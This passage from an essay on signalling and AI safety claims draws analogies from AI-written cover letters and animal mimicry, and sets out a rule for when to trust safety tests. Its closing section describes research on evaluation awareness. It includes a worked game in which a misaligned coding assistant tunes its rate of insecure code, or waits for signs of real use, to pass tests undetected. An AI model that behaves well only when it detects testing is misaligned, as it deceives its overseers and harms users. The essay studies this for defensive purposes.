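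By the spring of 2024 the average score had risen from 5.16 to 7.50, and letters from the site's own tool averaged 11.88. A letter one standard deviation better was now worth only $14.85, and its score no longer predicted a five-star job. Among letters written with the tool, the ones that took longer scored lower. Scores were more spread out than before, so the letters hadn't all become alike. Employers could still tell a well-tailored letter from a poor one, but they learned much less about the worker from the difference.

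In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2026) looked more closely at the months around the tool's launch, using 5.8 million applications for web programming and internet marketing jobs. They measured tailoring by the overlap in distinctive words between a letter and the job post. Only some membership plans included the tool, so they compared workers with and without access, before and after the launch. This comparison assumes that the effect of GPT-4, released a month earlier, had already settled. Using the tool raised tailoring by about 161%, and access to it helped weak writers most. Workers submitted over 75% of the AI-written letters within a minute of clicking the tool.

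The link between tailoring and callbacks (an employer opening a private chat with an applicant) weakened by 52%, and the link between tailoring and job offers disappeared. Employers shifted to other evidence, and the link between callbacks and a worker's reputation score, which summarises past jobs and reviews, grew 22% stronger.

They did so quickly, which supports the premise that receivers learn. The drop appeared in the first month. It was 51% among employers who had hired on the site before and 28.5% among those who hadn't, so experience helped, but newcomers also had some idea of what was happening. The learning was incomplete, because employers in Galdin and Silbert's study still gave good letters some weight in 2024, when the scores didn't predict how the job would turn out. That may have been a mistake, or the letters may have shown something that star ratings miss, such as how keen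 a worker was. The later ratings also cover only 1,659 hires, compared with 8,185 before ChatGPT.

Tailoring also came to count for less in letters written without the tool. The link between tailoring and callbacks fell by 70% for AI-assisted letters and by 36% for the others. A worker who still wrote each letter by hand lost about a third of the benefit of tailoring because other people had stopped writing their own. A careful developer would lose out in the same way if its customers stopped believing safety reports in general. Disclosing AI use may help. In the two field experiments in *Labor market signals* (2026), recruiters who learned that applicants were using AI placed more value on good letters written by people. This helps an honest applicant only if recruiters can tell which letters people wrote.

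### Was the other evidence good enough?

Cui and colleagues found no change in the share of jobs that employers filled or workers completed, or in wages. Galdin and Silbert nevertheless give a reason to doubt that work histories replaced letters without much harm. They estimated workers' abilities from data from before ChatGPT, then simulated the same market with letters that carried no information. In the simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. More able workers tended to charge more, so they were hired less often once employers had little to compare except price. Employers as a group were hardly worse off, because the workers they hired charged less.

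The two findings are compatible, since a site can fill as many jobs as before with different people. Reputation was also a poor substitute for the letters. Galdin and Silbert estimate that everything employers could observe about a worker, including reputation, explained only about 3% of the variation in ability. The direction of the simulated change is more believable than its size, because real letters had not lost all their value by 2024 and the simulation leaves out AI's other effects on the market for coding work. Cui and colleagues followed the market for only a few months after the launch, and they warn that relying on histories favours established workers over newcomers.

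Qian and Yu (2026), in *Screening AI-equipped applicants*, show why receivers might go further. In their model, an employer sees each applicant's record and reads a report about qualities the record doesn't show. Applicants can exaggerate in the report, and some are better at it than others. If these differences are large enough, a strong report is more likely to come from a skilled exaggerator than from a better worker, and the best hiring rule comes close to using records alone. Qian and Yu call this *strategic feature collapse*. Their proof covers every possible hiring rule, including ones that use lotteries.

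Reports are still slightly useful. The employer can admit applicants with strong records directly and let some of the others qualify by submitting a report that meets a high standard. Even the best exaggerators can exaggerate only so much, so a high enough standard still keeps out weak applicants. As differences in skill at exaggerating grow, fewer people get in this way, but those who do can be better than the ones they displace. A regulator could likewise judge established developers on their records and offer new ones an optional, much harder test. The proof assumes that skill at exaggerating is unrelated to quality among people with the same record. That may be wrong for AI tools, which seem to help weaker applicants most.

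### When AI sharpens a signal

AI can also make a signal more informative. Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright (2026), in *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, model a pitch, such as a cover letter or a business plan, whose quality is

s = a + e + g + ε,

where a is effort, e is the sender's expertise, g is the boost the sender gets from AI, and ε is luck. The receiver wants to know e but sees only s. Everything turns on the *covariance* of e and g, which is positive if experts tend to get the bigger boost and negative if beginners do.

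For example, let expertise and luck each have a variance of 1. Without AI, the pitch then accounts for half of the variation in expertise. (Effort drops out, because everyone in the model chooses the same amount.) Now add an AI boost with a variance of 0.5 and a covariance with expertise of c. The share becomes (1 + c)²/(2.5 + 2c). If the boost has nothing to do with expertise, c is zero and the share falls to 40%, since the boost is just more noise. If beginners gain more and c is −0.4, it falls to 21%. If experts gain more and c is 0.4, it rises to 59%. The break-even point here is about 0.21, so a slight advantage for experts isn't enough. (In principle a very negative covariance would help too. If AI lifted beginners so far that they overtook the experts, a receiver who knew this could prefer the worse pitches.)

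The researchers then ran experiments in which job candidates and entrepreneurs wrote pitches with and without ChatGPT, and employers and investors judged their expertise. Because the researchers knew each writer's real experience, they could measure the mistakes. Access to ChatGPT increased errors by 4 to 9% on average. Evaluators also became 6 to 9% more interested in more expensive evidence, such as background investigations. The estimated covariance was slightly negative, which fits the loss of accuracy, but it was not quite statistically significant. Among writers from non-English-speaking countries, however, experts gained more from ChatGPT than beginners did, and evaluators judged them more accurately, perhaps because poor English had been hiding what the experts knew.

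In an interview with Benzell and Fradkin, also titled *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, Cowgill suggested that the design of a test affects who gains from AI. If many people already score near the maximum, AI can't help the best of them much, but it raises everyone else's scores. If a test leaves more room for high scores, skilled people might use AI to increase their lead. He gave the example of AI art, where a trained artist knows how to describe a picture and gets a much better one from the software than a novice does.

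A safety questionnaire with thirty boxes to tick has a low maximum score, and any developer can use AI to reach it. Results can vary more when the test measures how long a hostile team takes to break a model's safeguards. A developer with a capable safety team could use AI to find and repair many more weaknesses, while one without such a team might not know where to begin. If so, AI would widen the gap between them. Nobody has run Cowgill's experiment on developers, so this is only a reason to prefer tests that leave room for stronger developers to score higher.

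### What the seller of AI assistance does

The discussion so far has assumed that the price of AI help is fixed. *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (Vaccari, 2026) adds a company that sells the help and sets its quality and price. Its customers are strong and weak applicants who want a good assessment. Applicants can produce a written application, which AI can improve, and *hard evidence*, such as a supervised work trial, which AI can't improve. Even with AI assistance, hard evidence is much more difficult to produce for an unsafe or weak sender than for a safe or strong one. The receiver can handle only a limited amount of hard evidence from each applicant and doesn't know who has bought AI help.

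Weak applicants save more effort with AI than strong ones do, so they start buying it for less ambitious applications. Over some range, a weak applicant with AI can therefore improve an application at less cost than a strong applicant working alone, and a slightly better application doesn't show that the applicant is strong. A strong applicant who wants to stand out has to produce a far better one, and may decide that recognition isn't worth the extra cost. Strong and weak applicants then submit equally good applications. This can happen even though the strong applicant could produce any given application at a lower total cost. With the rounds of testing, by contrast, safe and unsafe developers became indistinguishable only once each round cost the unsafe developer less than the safe one.

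In other cases, only some weak applicants imitate the strong ones, and the rest submit a basic application that reveals they are weak. Or the signals still separate all the strong applicants from the weak ones, but the strong have to write so much more that the extra work outweighs what AI saves them. This inflation makes society worse off even though the receiver is perfectly informed. Competition between sellers of the same tool pushes its price down to cost and keeps the signals fully informative, but it doesn't stop the inflation. Weak applicants can then imitate more cheaply, so strong ones have to write even more.

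Vaccari finds, surprisingly, that a receiver with more capacity to check hard evidence can end up knowing less. In his example, 95% of applicants are strong, and passing for strong instead of weak is worth 1. If the receiver can't check any hard evidence, only the written application can deter weak applicants from posing as strong. Strong applicants need a lot of AI help to write one good enough to do that, so the seller designs its tool for them, and the receiver can tell strong applicants from weak ones.

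Suppose a rule requires the receiver to have a capacity of 0.9, so that a weak applicant who completes all the hard evidence spends 0.9 on it. The written application then has to add only 0.1 to deter weak applicants, and strong applicants need much less AI help. The seller does better by selling to weak applicants instead. They spend 0.9 on the hard evidence and 0.05 on the application. The total, 0.95, is exactly what they gain by passing for an average applicant in a group that is 95% strong. Strong applicants could gain only another 0.05 by standing out, and doing so would cost them more than that. Everyone therefore submits the same evidence, and the receiver can no longer tell who is weak.

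This is an argument against stopping at 0.9. At a capacity of 1 or more, hard evidence deters weak applicants by itself, and the receiver can tell everyone apart again. The result also depends on a single seller that redesigns its product in response to the rule. A receiver that foresaw the outcome would not choose the higher capacity. Large AI developers can use their own models to write safety reports, so the seller's incentives matter less for them. Those incentives could matter for small companies that buy software to prepare safety documents, if one supplier dominates that market.

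The model also assumes that the trial is hard evidence. *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) instead assumes that AI hides differences in ability during a work trial, so employers eventually give up trials and ask for credentials. It calls its prediction about AI an untested hypothesis. The disagreement is largely about supervision, because a trial in which candidates can quietly use AI is no better evidence than a written application. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) suggests that evaluations which prohibit AI may restore a signal's value, but somebody has to enforce the ban.

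### Which safety documents resemble cover letters

A cover letter was informative because writing a specific, well-organised page took a little effort, and unsuitable applicants didn't bother. Several safety documents have worked in much the same way. A detailed account of how a developer assessed a new model used to suggest that knowledgeable people had spent time on it. AI can now draft such an account from a few notes, and it can do the same for answers to an assessor's questionnaire, incident response plans and the written argument of a safety case. Receivers should expect these documents to get longer and better, but should not take the improvement as a sign of greater care.

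Test results are harder to classify. Anyone can claim that attackers succeeded 1.0% of the time. If nobody outside the company can repeat the test, that number is little more credible than a written assurance. It is more credible if an outside firm ran the attacks and would lose business by misreporting the results. METR's assessment of Mythos 5.1 contained both kinds of material, though most of it came from Anthropic.

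A developer's record, including past incidents and whether its earlier statements about risk turned out to be right, is the closest thing it has to a work history. Fifty good reviews help predict how a freelancer will do on the next job because the same person will be doing it. A new AI model may differ a great deal from the last one, so the developer's record is better evidence about the company's habits than about the model it is now selling.

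The comparison with job applications is weakest on the effort and risk of faking. Using AI to write a cover letter is legal and ordinary, and saves a minute or two of work. AI can write up a safety test just as easily, but somebody still has to run the test or invent the results. Inventing them is fraud, which employees may expose and courts may punish. AI writing therefore threatens the credibility of a safety report's descriptions and arguments more than that of its measurements, unless AI also makes the tests easy to pass.

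People who rely on safety claims also learn more slowly than employers do. An employer on Freelancer.com sees the finished work soon after hiring, and employers who had seen such work discounted cover letters much more heavily than those who had not. A hospital may use an unsafe model for years before anything goes wrong, and a regulator may never see the kind of accident it most wants to prevent. Unsafe developers could therefore keep benefiting from a marker long after it stopped being evidence of safety.

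On the other hand, an employer in Cui and colleagues' data had about fifty applications to read for each job, most of them from strangers. A regulator deals with a handful of large developers and can question each of them for months about a single report.

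## How many imitators a signal can bear

Even a regulator that questions a developer for months will sometimes approve an unsafe AI model. Approval can still be useful after one such mistake, but enough of them would make it worthless. Biologists measure this with the mimic-to-model ratio, or *imitator ratio*, which is the number of imitators divided by the number of originals, counting only senders that show the marker. In the earlier example, where 85 AI models passed a test and 5 of them were unsafe, the ratio was 5 to 80, or about 0.06. The ratio rises faster than the percentage of imitators among those showing the marker. It is 0.11 when imitators make up 10%, 1 at 50%, and 9 at 90%.

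A signal tends to become less useful to imitators as more of them use it. A bird that eats several hoverflies without being stung learns that yellow and black bands often mean food, and attacks more banded insects. Each new hoverfly makes the bands less useful to other hoverflies, and often to wasps too. Receivers of safety claims learn from harm instead. When some of the unsafe systems they rely on cause accidents, the signal becomes less valuable to the next unsafe developer that uses it.

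*Frequency-dependent Batesian mimicry maintains colour polymorphism in a sea snake population* (Shine, Brown and Goiran, 2022) tests for this effect using 18 years of surveys off New Caledonia. The researchers caught 1,427 sea snakes of a harmless species. Most were black, but about a tenth had black and white bands like those of venomous snakes in the same bays. After years when banded snakes were unusually common, fewer new banded snakes joined the population. This fits the theory, but the same was true of black snakes, which don't seem to imitate anything. A share that is high by chance one year will also tend to fall the next, so the surveys are only weak evidence that predators were responsible.

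Aggressive mimicry on coral reefs is a closer parallel to false safety claims. Cote and Cheney (2004), in *Distance-dependent costs and benefits of aggressive mimicry in a cleaning symbiosis*, define it as a predatory species' resemblance to one that is harmless or helpful to the victim. Bluestriped fangblennies have the same colours as young cleaner wrasses, which eat parasites off other fish, but the fangblennies tear off flesh and scales. According to *Frequency-dependent success of aggressive mimics in a cleaning symbiosis*, their attacks succeeded more often where fangblennies were rarer relative to wrasses. Attacks also succeeded more often where there were more fish to attack, perhaps because each victim had few chances to learn. An unsafe developer with thousands of small customers may have a similar advantage over one with a single large customer.

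### What receivers do as imitators become common

In 1960 the biologist Jane Brower tested how common harmless imitators could become before starlings stopped avoiding them. She painted a green band on mealworms and made some of them, the originals, bitter with quinine. The birds rejected about 80% of the imitators when these made up 10%, 30% or 60% of the banded mealworms, but only 17% when they made up 90%. Most of the protection therefore disappeared somewhere between 1.5 and 9 imitators per original.

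*The Evolution of Imperfect Mimicry*, a review by Gilbert (2005), lists several conditions under which imitators can be more common than originals, although biologists had long assumed they must be rarer. The original may be very nasty, the imitator may be poor food, or the predator may have plenty of other things to eat.

Dill (1975), in *Calculated risk-taking by predators as a factor in Batesian mimicry*, found a more gradual change when he used a person as the predator. The blindfolded subject tapped a finger across a table to find sandpaper discs, which stood for originals and imitators, and cardboard discs, which stood for other prey. A noise simulated hunger by growing louder until the subject picked up a disc that counted as edible. Picking up an original brought a squirt of vinegar in the mouth. The subject picked up 15% of the sandpaper discs touched when originals outnumbered imitators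 nine to one, 22% when the numbers were equal, and 57% when imitators outnumbered originals nine to one. People who depend on safety claims may well become more or less trusting gradually too.

The ratio of imitators to originals also seems to affect whether birds in the wild tell them apart. Finkbeiner, Salazar and colleagues (2018), in *Frequency dependence shapes the adaptive landscape of imperfect Batesian mimicry*, put out 500 paper copies of each of two similar butterflies in a Costa Rican forest and as many in Ecuador, with plasticine bodies that recorded beak marks. In Costa Rica, where the two species are about equally common, birds attacked the imitator 56 times and the original 30 times. In Ecuador, where the original is much more common, the counts were 9 and 10. With so few attacks in Ecuador, the study could have missed a real difference there, although the researchers doubt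 it. They also inferred from what the original's caterpillars eat that it tastes bad, and the two forests differ in other ways besides their butterflies.

### The cost of a mistake

A receiver's caution should also depend on what it loses by being wrong. Mappes, Alatalo and Lindström (1997), in *Imperfect Batesian mimicry*, fed great tits one prey item at a time, varying both the share of originals and how bitter they were. Originals and imitators both survived better when there were fewer imitators. Originals also survived better when they were more bitter, but the published summary mentions only "indications" that this protected imitators, and the effect was not statistically significant. Gilbert describes the result more definitely, writing that when the originals were very bitter, the birds didn't bother to distinguish them from imitators, whatever the proportions.

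Birds tolerate bitter food fairly well, so the penalty may have been too mild. *Model aversiveness and the evolution of imperfect Batesian mimics* (Pike and Burman, 2023) tested a harsher penalty on 30 staff and students at a British university. Each participant saw 30 patterns of blue and yellow pixels and chose whether to attack each one. Originals were about half blue, while imitators ranged from about 20% to 80% blue. Attacking an imitator won a point. Attacking an original lost a point and set off a wristband, which gave some participants a mild electric shock and the others a vibration.

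People threatened with a shock spared poorer likenesses than people in the vibration group did. The difference in blue or yellow between the spared imitators and the originals was about 5.6 percentage points larger in the shock group. People in that group also took longer to attack close likenesses, but they were not significantly better at avoiding originals. The threat of a shock seems to have made them more cautious without improving their ability to tell imitators from originals.

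In *Mapping the adaptive landscape of Batesian mimicry using 3D-printed stimuli*, Taylor, Watson and colleagues (2025) tested whether predators spare some imitators because they can't see the difference, using wild great tits near Cambridge. They scanned real wasps and flies, printed a series of forms in between, and fixed these to the lids of small dishes. Every dish held a mealworm except those marked with the pure wasp. The birds trained for three weeks on the pure flies and wasps before they met the intermediate forms. About ten days after that, they could tell wasps from even the best imitators, which looked more like wasps than any living hoverfly does.

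Birds may therefore leave poor imitators alone to avoid a risk, even though they could learn to tell the difference. The experiment couldn't show how much risk matters, because a bird that opened the wrong dish lost only a little time. The birds also had unusually good conditions for learning. They found out whether they were right as soon as they lifted a lid, and they could compare dozens of dishes side by side. Someone choosing an AI model for a hospital rarely has either advantage.

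### Ratios and numbers

When the percentage of imitators rose in Brower's experiment, the number of originals fell. Either change could have made the starlings bolder. *Optimal-Foraging Predator Favors Commensalistic Batesian Mimicry* (Honma, Takakura and Nishida, 2008) separated the two changes in a simulation of 5,000 predators. Each predator kept an estimate of how good the banded prey were. Eating an original lowered the estimate, eating an imitator usually raised it, and forgetting slowly pushed it back up. The predator attacked banded prey only if they seemed at least as good as the other food available.

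Extra imitators harmed the originals only when other food was scarcer. When it was plentiful, the number of originals mattered more than their ratio to imitators. Suppose one sting puts a bird off banded insects for a month. During that month the bird eats neither wasps nor hoverflies, whether ten hoverflies fly past or a hundred. Once it starts attacking again, it will get its next sting sooner if there are more wasps. In an experiment with real birds, Lindström, Alatalo and colleagues (*The Effect of Alternative Prey*, 2004) also found that birds eliminated poor imitators when other prey was scarce but preyed on them less when it was abundant.

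Customers learn to avoid certified products from accidents, as predators learn to avoid prey from stings, but here the imitators cause the harm. The risk therefore depends on the number of unsafe products in use. Suppose each unsafe product has a 2% chance of causing a public accident in any month, and customers then avoid every certified product for half a year. In a market with 1,000 safe products and 5 unsafe ones, the chance of such an accident is about 10% a month. With 10,000 safe products and 50 unsafe ones, the ratio is the same but the chance is about 64%. Customers in the larger market would avoid certified products most of the time, even though the certificate was equally accurate in both markets.

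### The receiver's rule

A receiver that can estimate the ratio can set its strictness accordingly, rather than learn by accident. In 1989 the biologist H. Kern Reeve modeled how strict an animal, such as a guard bee at the entrance to a hive, should be when welcome and unwelcome visitors look alike. The best threshold depends on how often the animal meets each kind of visitor and how much harm each kind of mistake does. Scharf, Suarez and colleagues (2020), in *The evolution of conspecific acceptance threshold models*, found 45 papers that had drawn hypotheses directly from Reeve's models. About 80% reported results that agreed with the predictions, and 9% reported results that disagreed. Honeybees, for example, let in more strangers when nectar is plentiful and robbery does the hive less harm. The review is not a formal statistical synthesis, and Reeve is one of its authors, but the basic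 idea has mostly held up in a wide range of animals.

For safety claims, the rule follows from a short calculation. Suppose relying on a safe system brings a benefit b, relying on an unsafe one does harm h, and refusing a system brings nothing. If S safe systems and U unsafe ones show the marker, relying on all of them is worth bS − hU. The receiver should rely on the marker only if this is positive, which means

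U/S < b/h.

The left side is the imitator ratio, and the right side is the benefit of a correct decision divided by the harm of a wrong one.

Suppose a regulator tests 1,000 systems, of which 100 are unsafe. The test passes 95% of the safe ones, and an unsafe system does 50 times as much harm as a safe one does good. The limit is then 1/50, or 0.02. The other figures depend on how many unsafe systems pass. In the last column, the benefit of one safe system is 1.

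| Unsafe systems that pass | Safe systems passing | Unsafe systems passing | Imitator ratio | Value of relying on every pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 855 | 5 | 0.006 | +605 |
| 17% | 855 | 17 | 0.020 | +5 |
| 18% | 855 | 18 | 0.021 | −45 |
| 90% | 855 | 90 | 0.105 | −3,645 |

Before any testing, the ratio of unsafe to safe systems is 100 to 900, or 0.11, which is high enough that the regulator should refuse them all. If only 5% of unsafe systems pass the test, it is worthwhile to rely on the 860 systems that pass. If 90% of unsafe systems pass, the ratio hardly changes, and the regulator should still refuse them all. But the regulator sees only the overall pass rate, which is 86% in the first case and 94.5% in the second, so it could easily mistake the worse result for an improvement in safety.

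A regulator considering a lower pass mark should apply the rule separately to the systems that the change would let in. The ratio among all passing systems can stay below the limit even when the change does more harm than good. Suppose only 5% of unsafe systems pass now, and a lower mark would admit another 30 safe systems and 10 unsafe ones. The ratio among all passing systems would be 15 to 885, or 0.017, which is still below 0.02. But the ratio among the added systems would be 0.33, and they would bring a benefit of 30 and harm of 500.

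The benefit also has to be the gain over the next best option. If a hospital can already get most of what an AI model offers from older software, the benefit of relying on a safe model might be only 0.2. The limit then falls to 0.2/50, or 0.004, and the version of the test that only 5% of unsafe systems pass would no longer be good enough for that hospital.

Receivers also differ in the harm they face. If an accident would do 10 units of harm to a customer but 50 in total to the public, the customer's limit is 0.1 and the public's is 0.02. At a ratio of 0.05, the customer should buy and the regulator should object, and both would be applying the rule correctly.

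### Why starlings can tolerate more than regulators

As in the earlier comparison of a bird with a hospital, the same stakes lead to opposite limits. A bird gains by attacking only if the number of imitators per original exceeds the harm of a sting divided by the value of a meal, which is the inverse of the regulator's limit. If Brower's starlings were following this rule, the harm of one mouthful of quinine equalled the benefit of between 1.5 and 9 plain mealworms.

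If a mistake does 50 times as much harm as a correct decision does good, a bird should keep avoiding banded insects until imitators outnumber originals by 50 to 1. A regulator facing the same stakes should stop relying on a marker of safety once there is more than one imitator for every 50 originals. The two limits differ by a factor of 2,500. If the harm doubles, the bird can tolerate 100 imitators for each original, but the regulator only one for every 100 originals.

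The risk of a severe mistake therefore protects imitators of danger, as the shocks did in Pike and Burman's experiment, but makes imitators of safety more likely to be rejected. A regulator that refuses doubtful cases will reject poor imitators first, then safe developers whose evidence is not much better than an imitator's.

This doesn't drive out all imitators. In the hybrid equilibrium mentioned earlier, receivers act on a marker only some of the time, so relying on it and refusing it must be equally good for them. Otherwise they would always do one or the other. The ratio of imitators to honest senders therefore settles at the limit, which in the regulator's example would be about 17 unsafe systems to 855 safe ones. At that ratio, the marker is almost useless to the receiver. The ratio also settles there only if receivers notice when it has risen too far.

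### Few developers, unknown ratios and shared tricks

Only a handful of companies build the most advanced AI models, too few to treat as a population like a forest's hoverflies. The rule still works for a single system, because U/S is then the odds that a system that has passed is unsafe. In the first row of the table, those odds are 1 to 171.

A small group provides too few cases for anyone to learn the odds by watching. Suppose a regulator approves 20 models a year. If 5% of unsafe models pass, it will approve an unsafe one about once every nine years. If 90% pass, it will approve about two a year and might discover the problem fairly soon. But if the ratio is just below the limit, telling it from one twice as high would take decades, even if the regulator quickly discovered every unsafe model it had approved. With so few senders, the regulator can't rely on imitation to undermine itself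 in time. But it can question each developer and adjust the odds in each case based on what it learns.

A receiver usually won't know the true ratio, but only needs to know whether it is above or below the limit. In the example, relying on the test is worthwhile as long as no more than about 17% of unsafe systems pass. The regulator could check this by deliberately building some unsafe systems and testing them. If 17% of unsafe systems could pass, sixteen in a row would fail only about 5% of the time, so sixteen failures would be fairly good evidence that the test is strict enough. However, this evidence depends on systems built to fail resembling those that a developer has built to pass.

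The other uncertain figure is the share of all systems that are unsafe, which the example assumed was 10%. If only 5% of unsafe systems pass the test, the regulator can rely on it until about 27% of all systems are unsafe. A receiver that can't tell which side of the limit it is on may do better to pay for a closer inspection.

The objection that imitators' test results are correlated is harder to answer. Two developers that train their models on the same leaked test questions will both pass, and an unsafe model that recognises one test as a test will probably recognise the next. Suppose the regulator adds a second test, which also passes 95% of safe systems and 5% of unsafe ones. If the results are independent, the ratio of unsafe to safe systems among those that pass falls from 0.006 to about 0.0003. If the unsafe systems that pass the first test always pass the second, the ratio rises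 slightly, because the second test removes only safe systems.

A second test helps more if it checks for different things from the first. Taylor and colleagues found that crab spiders and mantises were worse than birds at telling their printed insects apart, so an imitation that fools a mantis may not fool a great tit. A fake that passes one questionnaire is more likely to pass a second if the same team wrote both.

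Correlation also makes averages misleading. Suppose the regulator believes that 5% of unsafe systems pass, but thinks a shared trick might be getting 90% of them through. Under the rule, it should rely on the test if it puts the chance of such a trick below about one in seven. At one in ten, relying on the test is worth 180 on average, with a nine-in-ten chance of gaining 605 and a one-in-ten chance of losing 3,645. Because the trick is shared, the regulator will get one of these two results for all the systems at once.

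The loss could also exceed 3,645, because hospitals that could cope with one failed system may not cope with ninety. If each unsafe system does twice the harm when ninety fail together, relying on the test loses 270 on average, so the regulator should refuse. Under these assumptions, it can rely on the test only if it estimates the chance of a shared trick at below about 7%.

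## AI models that behave well because they are being tested

Farmers in Asia have weeded rice by hand for centuries. One of the plants they pull out is barnyard grass, which usually sprawls and has reddish stems. In rice fields, though, a form has evolved that stands upright and has green stems, so a young plant is hard to tell from rice. The farmers produced this form by accident, because they removed the plants that looked least like rice and the ones they overlooked set seed. Biologists call this *Vavilovian mimicry*, after the Russian botanist Nikolai Vavilov.

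Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025) suggest in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* that training can lead an AI model to imitate good behaviour without intending to deceive anyone. Training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely, even if that behaviour only looks right to the grader. In one of their examples, a simulated robotic hand trained to grasp an object learned movements that only looked like grasping.

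In another example, researchers bred small self-copying programs and tried to weed out the ones that copied themselves fast, but checked the copying rate only in certain test episodes. The programs evolved to copy slowly in those episodes and fast the rest of the time. Unlike barnyard grass, which looks like rice whether or not anybody is weeding, these programs behaved well only during the test. Volkswagen's diesel cars did the same, but because people had deliberately written software that detected an emissions test and cut emissions until it was over.

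The comparison with weeds is too pessimistic in one respect. A safety test samples a model's behaviour, which is also what users care about, whereas a farmer checks a plant's looks but wants its grain. A model that has learned to refuse dangerous requests in tests has therefore often learned to refuse them outside tests too. After incidents with a model that worked on long tasks, OpenAI built new tests from the failures and found that improving on those tests also led to safer behaviour in real use. Weeding can also produce a useful crop. Vavilov thought that rye began as a weed in fields of other cereals and that this kind of selection eventually made it worth growing.

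A test also selects among models, as weeding selects among plants, only if its results affect which model the developer keeps. Suppose, as in the regulator's example, that 5% of unsafe models pass. A developer that tests one unsafe model has a 5% chance of being misled. If it discards each model that fails and trains another that is still unsafe, and each has an independent 5% chance of passing, there is about a 40% chance that at least one of the first ten will pass. This can happen even if the developer sincerely tries to fix the problem each time.

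AI models also differ from weeds in that they learn from huge amounts of text, some of which describes safety tests. A model might therefore recognise a test that no developer had used to train it.

### A thousand tests

Kovařík and colleagues use a simple game to show how much a clean test record can depend on whether an AI recognizes that it is being tested. A company has built an AI coding assistant and worries that it might deliberately write code with security holes. The company runs 1,000 tests and, if the assistant writes secure code in all of them, uses it 10,000 times. Before testing, the company thinks there is a 50% chance that the assistant is misaligned. An aligned assistant always writes secure code. The game assumes only that the assistant behaves as if it were choosing the best plan, not that it has desires or understanding.

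Suppose first that a misaligned assistant writes insecure code 1% of the time, at random. Its chance of passing all 1,000 tests is 0.99^1,000, or about 1 in 23,000. If the assistant was as likely as not to be misaligned before testing, a clean record lowers that probability to below 1 in 20,000. If a misaligned assistant passed by chance and the company released it, the company would get about 100 insecure programs.

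This calculation treats the 1% as fixed. Now suppose the assistant can choose its rate, and that it gains 1 from each insecure program it writes in real use and nothing from anything else. If it can't tell tests from real use, it has to use the same rate in both. With a higher rate, it would write more insecure programs after release but be less likely to be released.

| Rate of insecure code | Chance of passing all 1,000 tests | Insecure programs if released | Assistant's average gain |
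|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.004% | 100 | 0.004 |
| 1 in 500 | 14% | 20 | 2.7 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 37% | 10 | 3.7 |
| 1 in 2,000 | 61% | 5 | 3.0 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90% | 1 | 0.9 |

The best rate for a misaligned assistant is 1 insecure program in 1,001, which lets it pass about 37% of the time. A clean record then lowers the chance of misalignment from 50% to only about 27%, so it is much weaker evidence than before. Testing is still useful because it catches most misaligned assistants and limits the rest to about 10 insecure programs each.

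Running 10,000 tests would reduce the best rate to about 1 in 10,000, and a misaligned assistant would write only one insecure program on average after release. But its chance of passing would still be 37%. The extra tests would make the assistant behave better, but the company would learn no more about whether it was aligned.

These results depend on what the assistant gains from writing secure code after release. In the formula Kovařík and colleagues derive, if a secure program is worth even a thousandth as much to the assistant as an insecure one, its best strategy is never to write insecure code, because it would lose too much by failing a test. If it loses as much from each secure program as it gains from each insecure one, its best strategy is to write insecure code about half the time, and it fails a test almost immediately. Nobody knows which of these assumptions is closest to a real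 model.

If a misaligned assistant can always tell tests from real use, it writes secure code in every test and insecure code afterwards. Because it always passes, a clean record leaves the odds of misalignment unchanged at 50:50.

### Why more tests may add nothing

Real models can probably detect some tests but not others. Kovařík and colleagues therefore consider a version in which some inputs contain an unmistakable clue that they are tests, or that they are real, and the rest contain no clue. The assistant has no memory from one input to the next. A misaligned assistant will behave well on inputs that are clearly tests and badly on inputs that are clearly real. Its behaviour on the remaining inputs depends on whether clues are more common in tests or in real use.

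Suppose that 1% of real uses contain a clue and that tests never do. If the assistant writes insecure code only when it sees a clue, it is certain to pass the tests, and it then writes insecure code in 100 real uses, as many as the assistant with the fixed 1% rate. This is clearly a better strategy for it than also writing insecure code for 1 in 10,000 of the inputs without clues, which would add about one insecure program but also a 10% chance of failing the tests and losing the chance to write any.

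Running 10,000 tests, or a million, makes no difference to this assistant. With the payoffs used here, waiting for a clue is the best plan whenever more than about one in 1,000 real uses contains one. With 10,000 tests, that threshold falls to about one in 10,000, because misbehaving without a clue becomes riskier. Extra tests can therefore lead a misaligned assistant to stop taking risks that might expose it.

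Suppose instead that 90% of the tests contain a clue and real uses never do. An input without a clue is then probably real. Only the 100 tests without clues can catch the assistant, so its best rate of writing insecure programs on inputs without clues rises to about 1 in 100. It still passes 37% of the time, but writes about 100 insecure programs after release instead of 10. Adding 1,000 tests without clues would reduce that to about nine, but adding 1,000 with clues wouldn't reduce it.

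Kovařík and colleagues warn against applying such results from a simplified game directly to the real world. The game assumes that the company notices every insecure program and treats even one as proof of misalignment. In practice, aligned assistants make mistakes, and testers overlook some security holes. If testers can't recognise a certain kind of harm, running more tests won't reveal it, even if the model can't tell it is being tested.

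### How often models recognise a test

*Evaluation awareness* is an AI model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. The simplest way to look for it is to read the reasoning a model writes before it answers and count remarks about tests. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, first saw such remarks appear spontaneously in Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in perhaps 1 or 2% of cases, according to a talk by Apollo's Marius Hobbhahn, *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*.

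The share can grow during training. Apollo compared an early and a late version of a model from a single OpenAI training run and found that the share rose from 2% to 20.6%. That increase seemed to come from training the model to be more capable. Some training meant to improve the alignment of OpenAI's o3 also at least doubled its awareness of being tested. In one experiment, awareness increased over a fairly short training run even though researchers had first removed examples that mentioned a test. Hobbhahn concludes that developers who train modern models in this way should expect awareness to increase by default.

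By early 2026, models' awareness of being tested was interfering with outside evaluations. Anthropic gave Apollo access to two early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 in late January. Apollo found no extreme misalignment in preliminary tests, but the model often mentioned that it might be in a test. Apollo decided that it couldn't learn much about the model's alignment, good or bad, without substantial further experiments, so it didn't treat the favourable result as evidence of safety.

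Models can also mention tests less often while getting better at recognizing them. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* cites UK AI Security Institute figures showing that Opus 4.6 correctly identified tests 80% of the time, compared with 72% for its predecessor. Yet it disclosed awareness of being tested in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. Someone who read only what the models wrote would have concluded that awareness had fallen by almost four-fifths.

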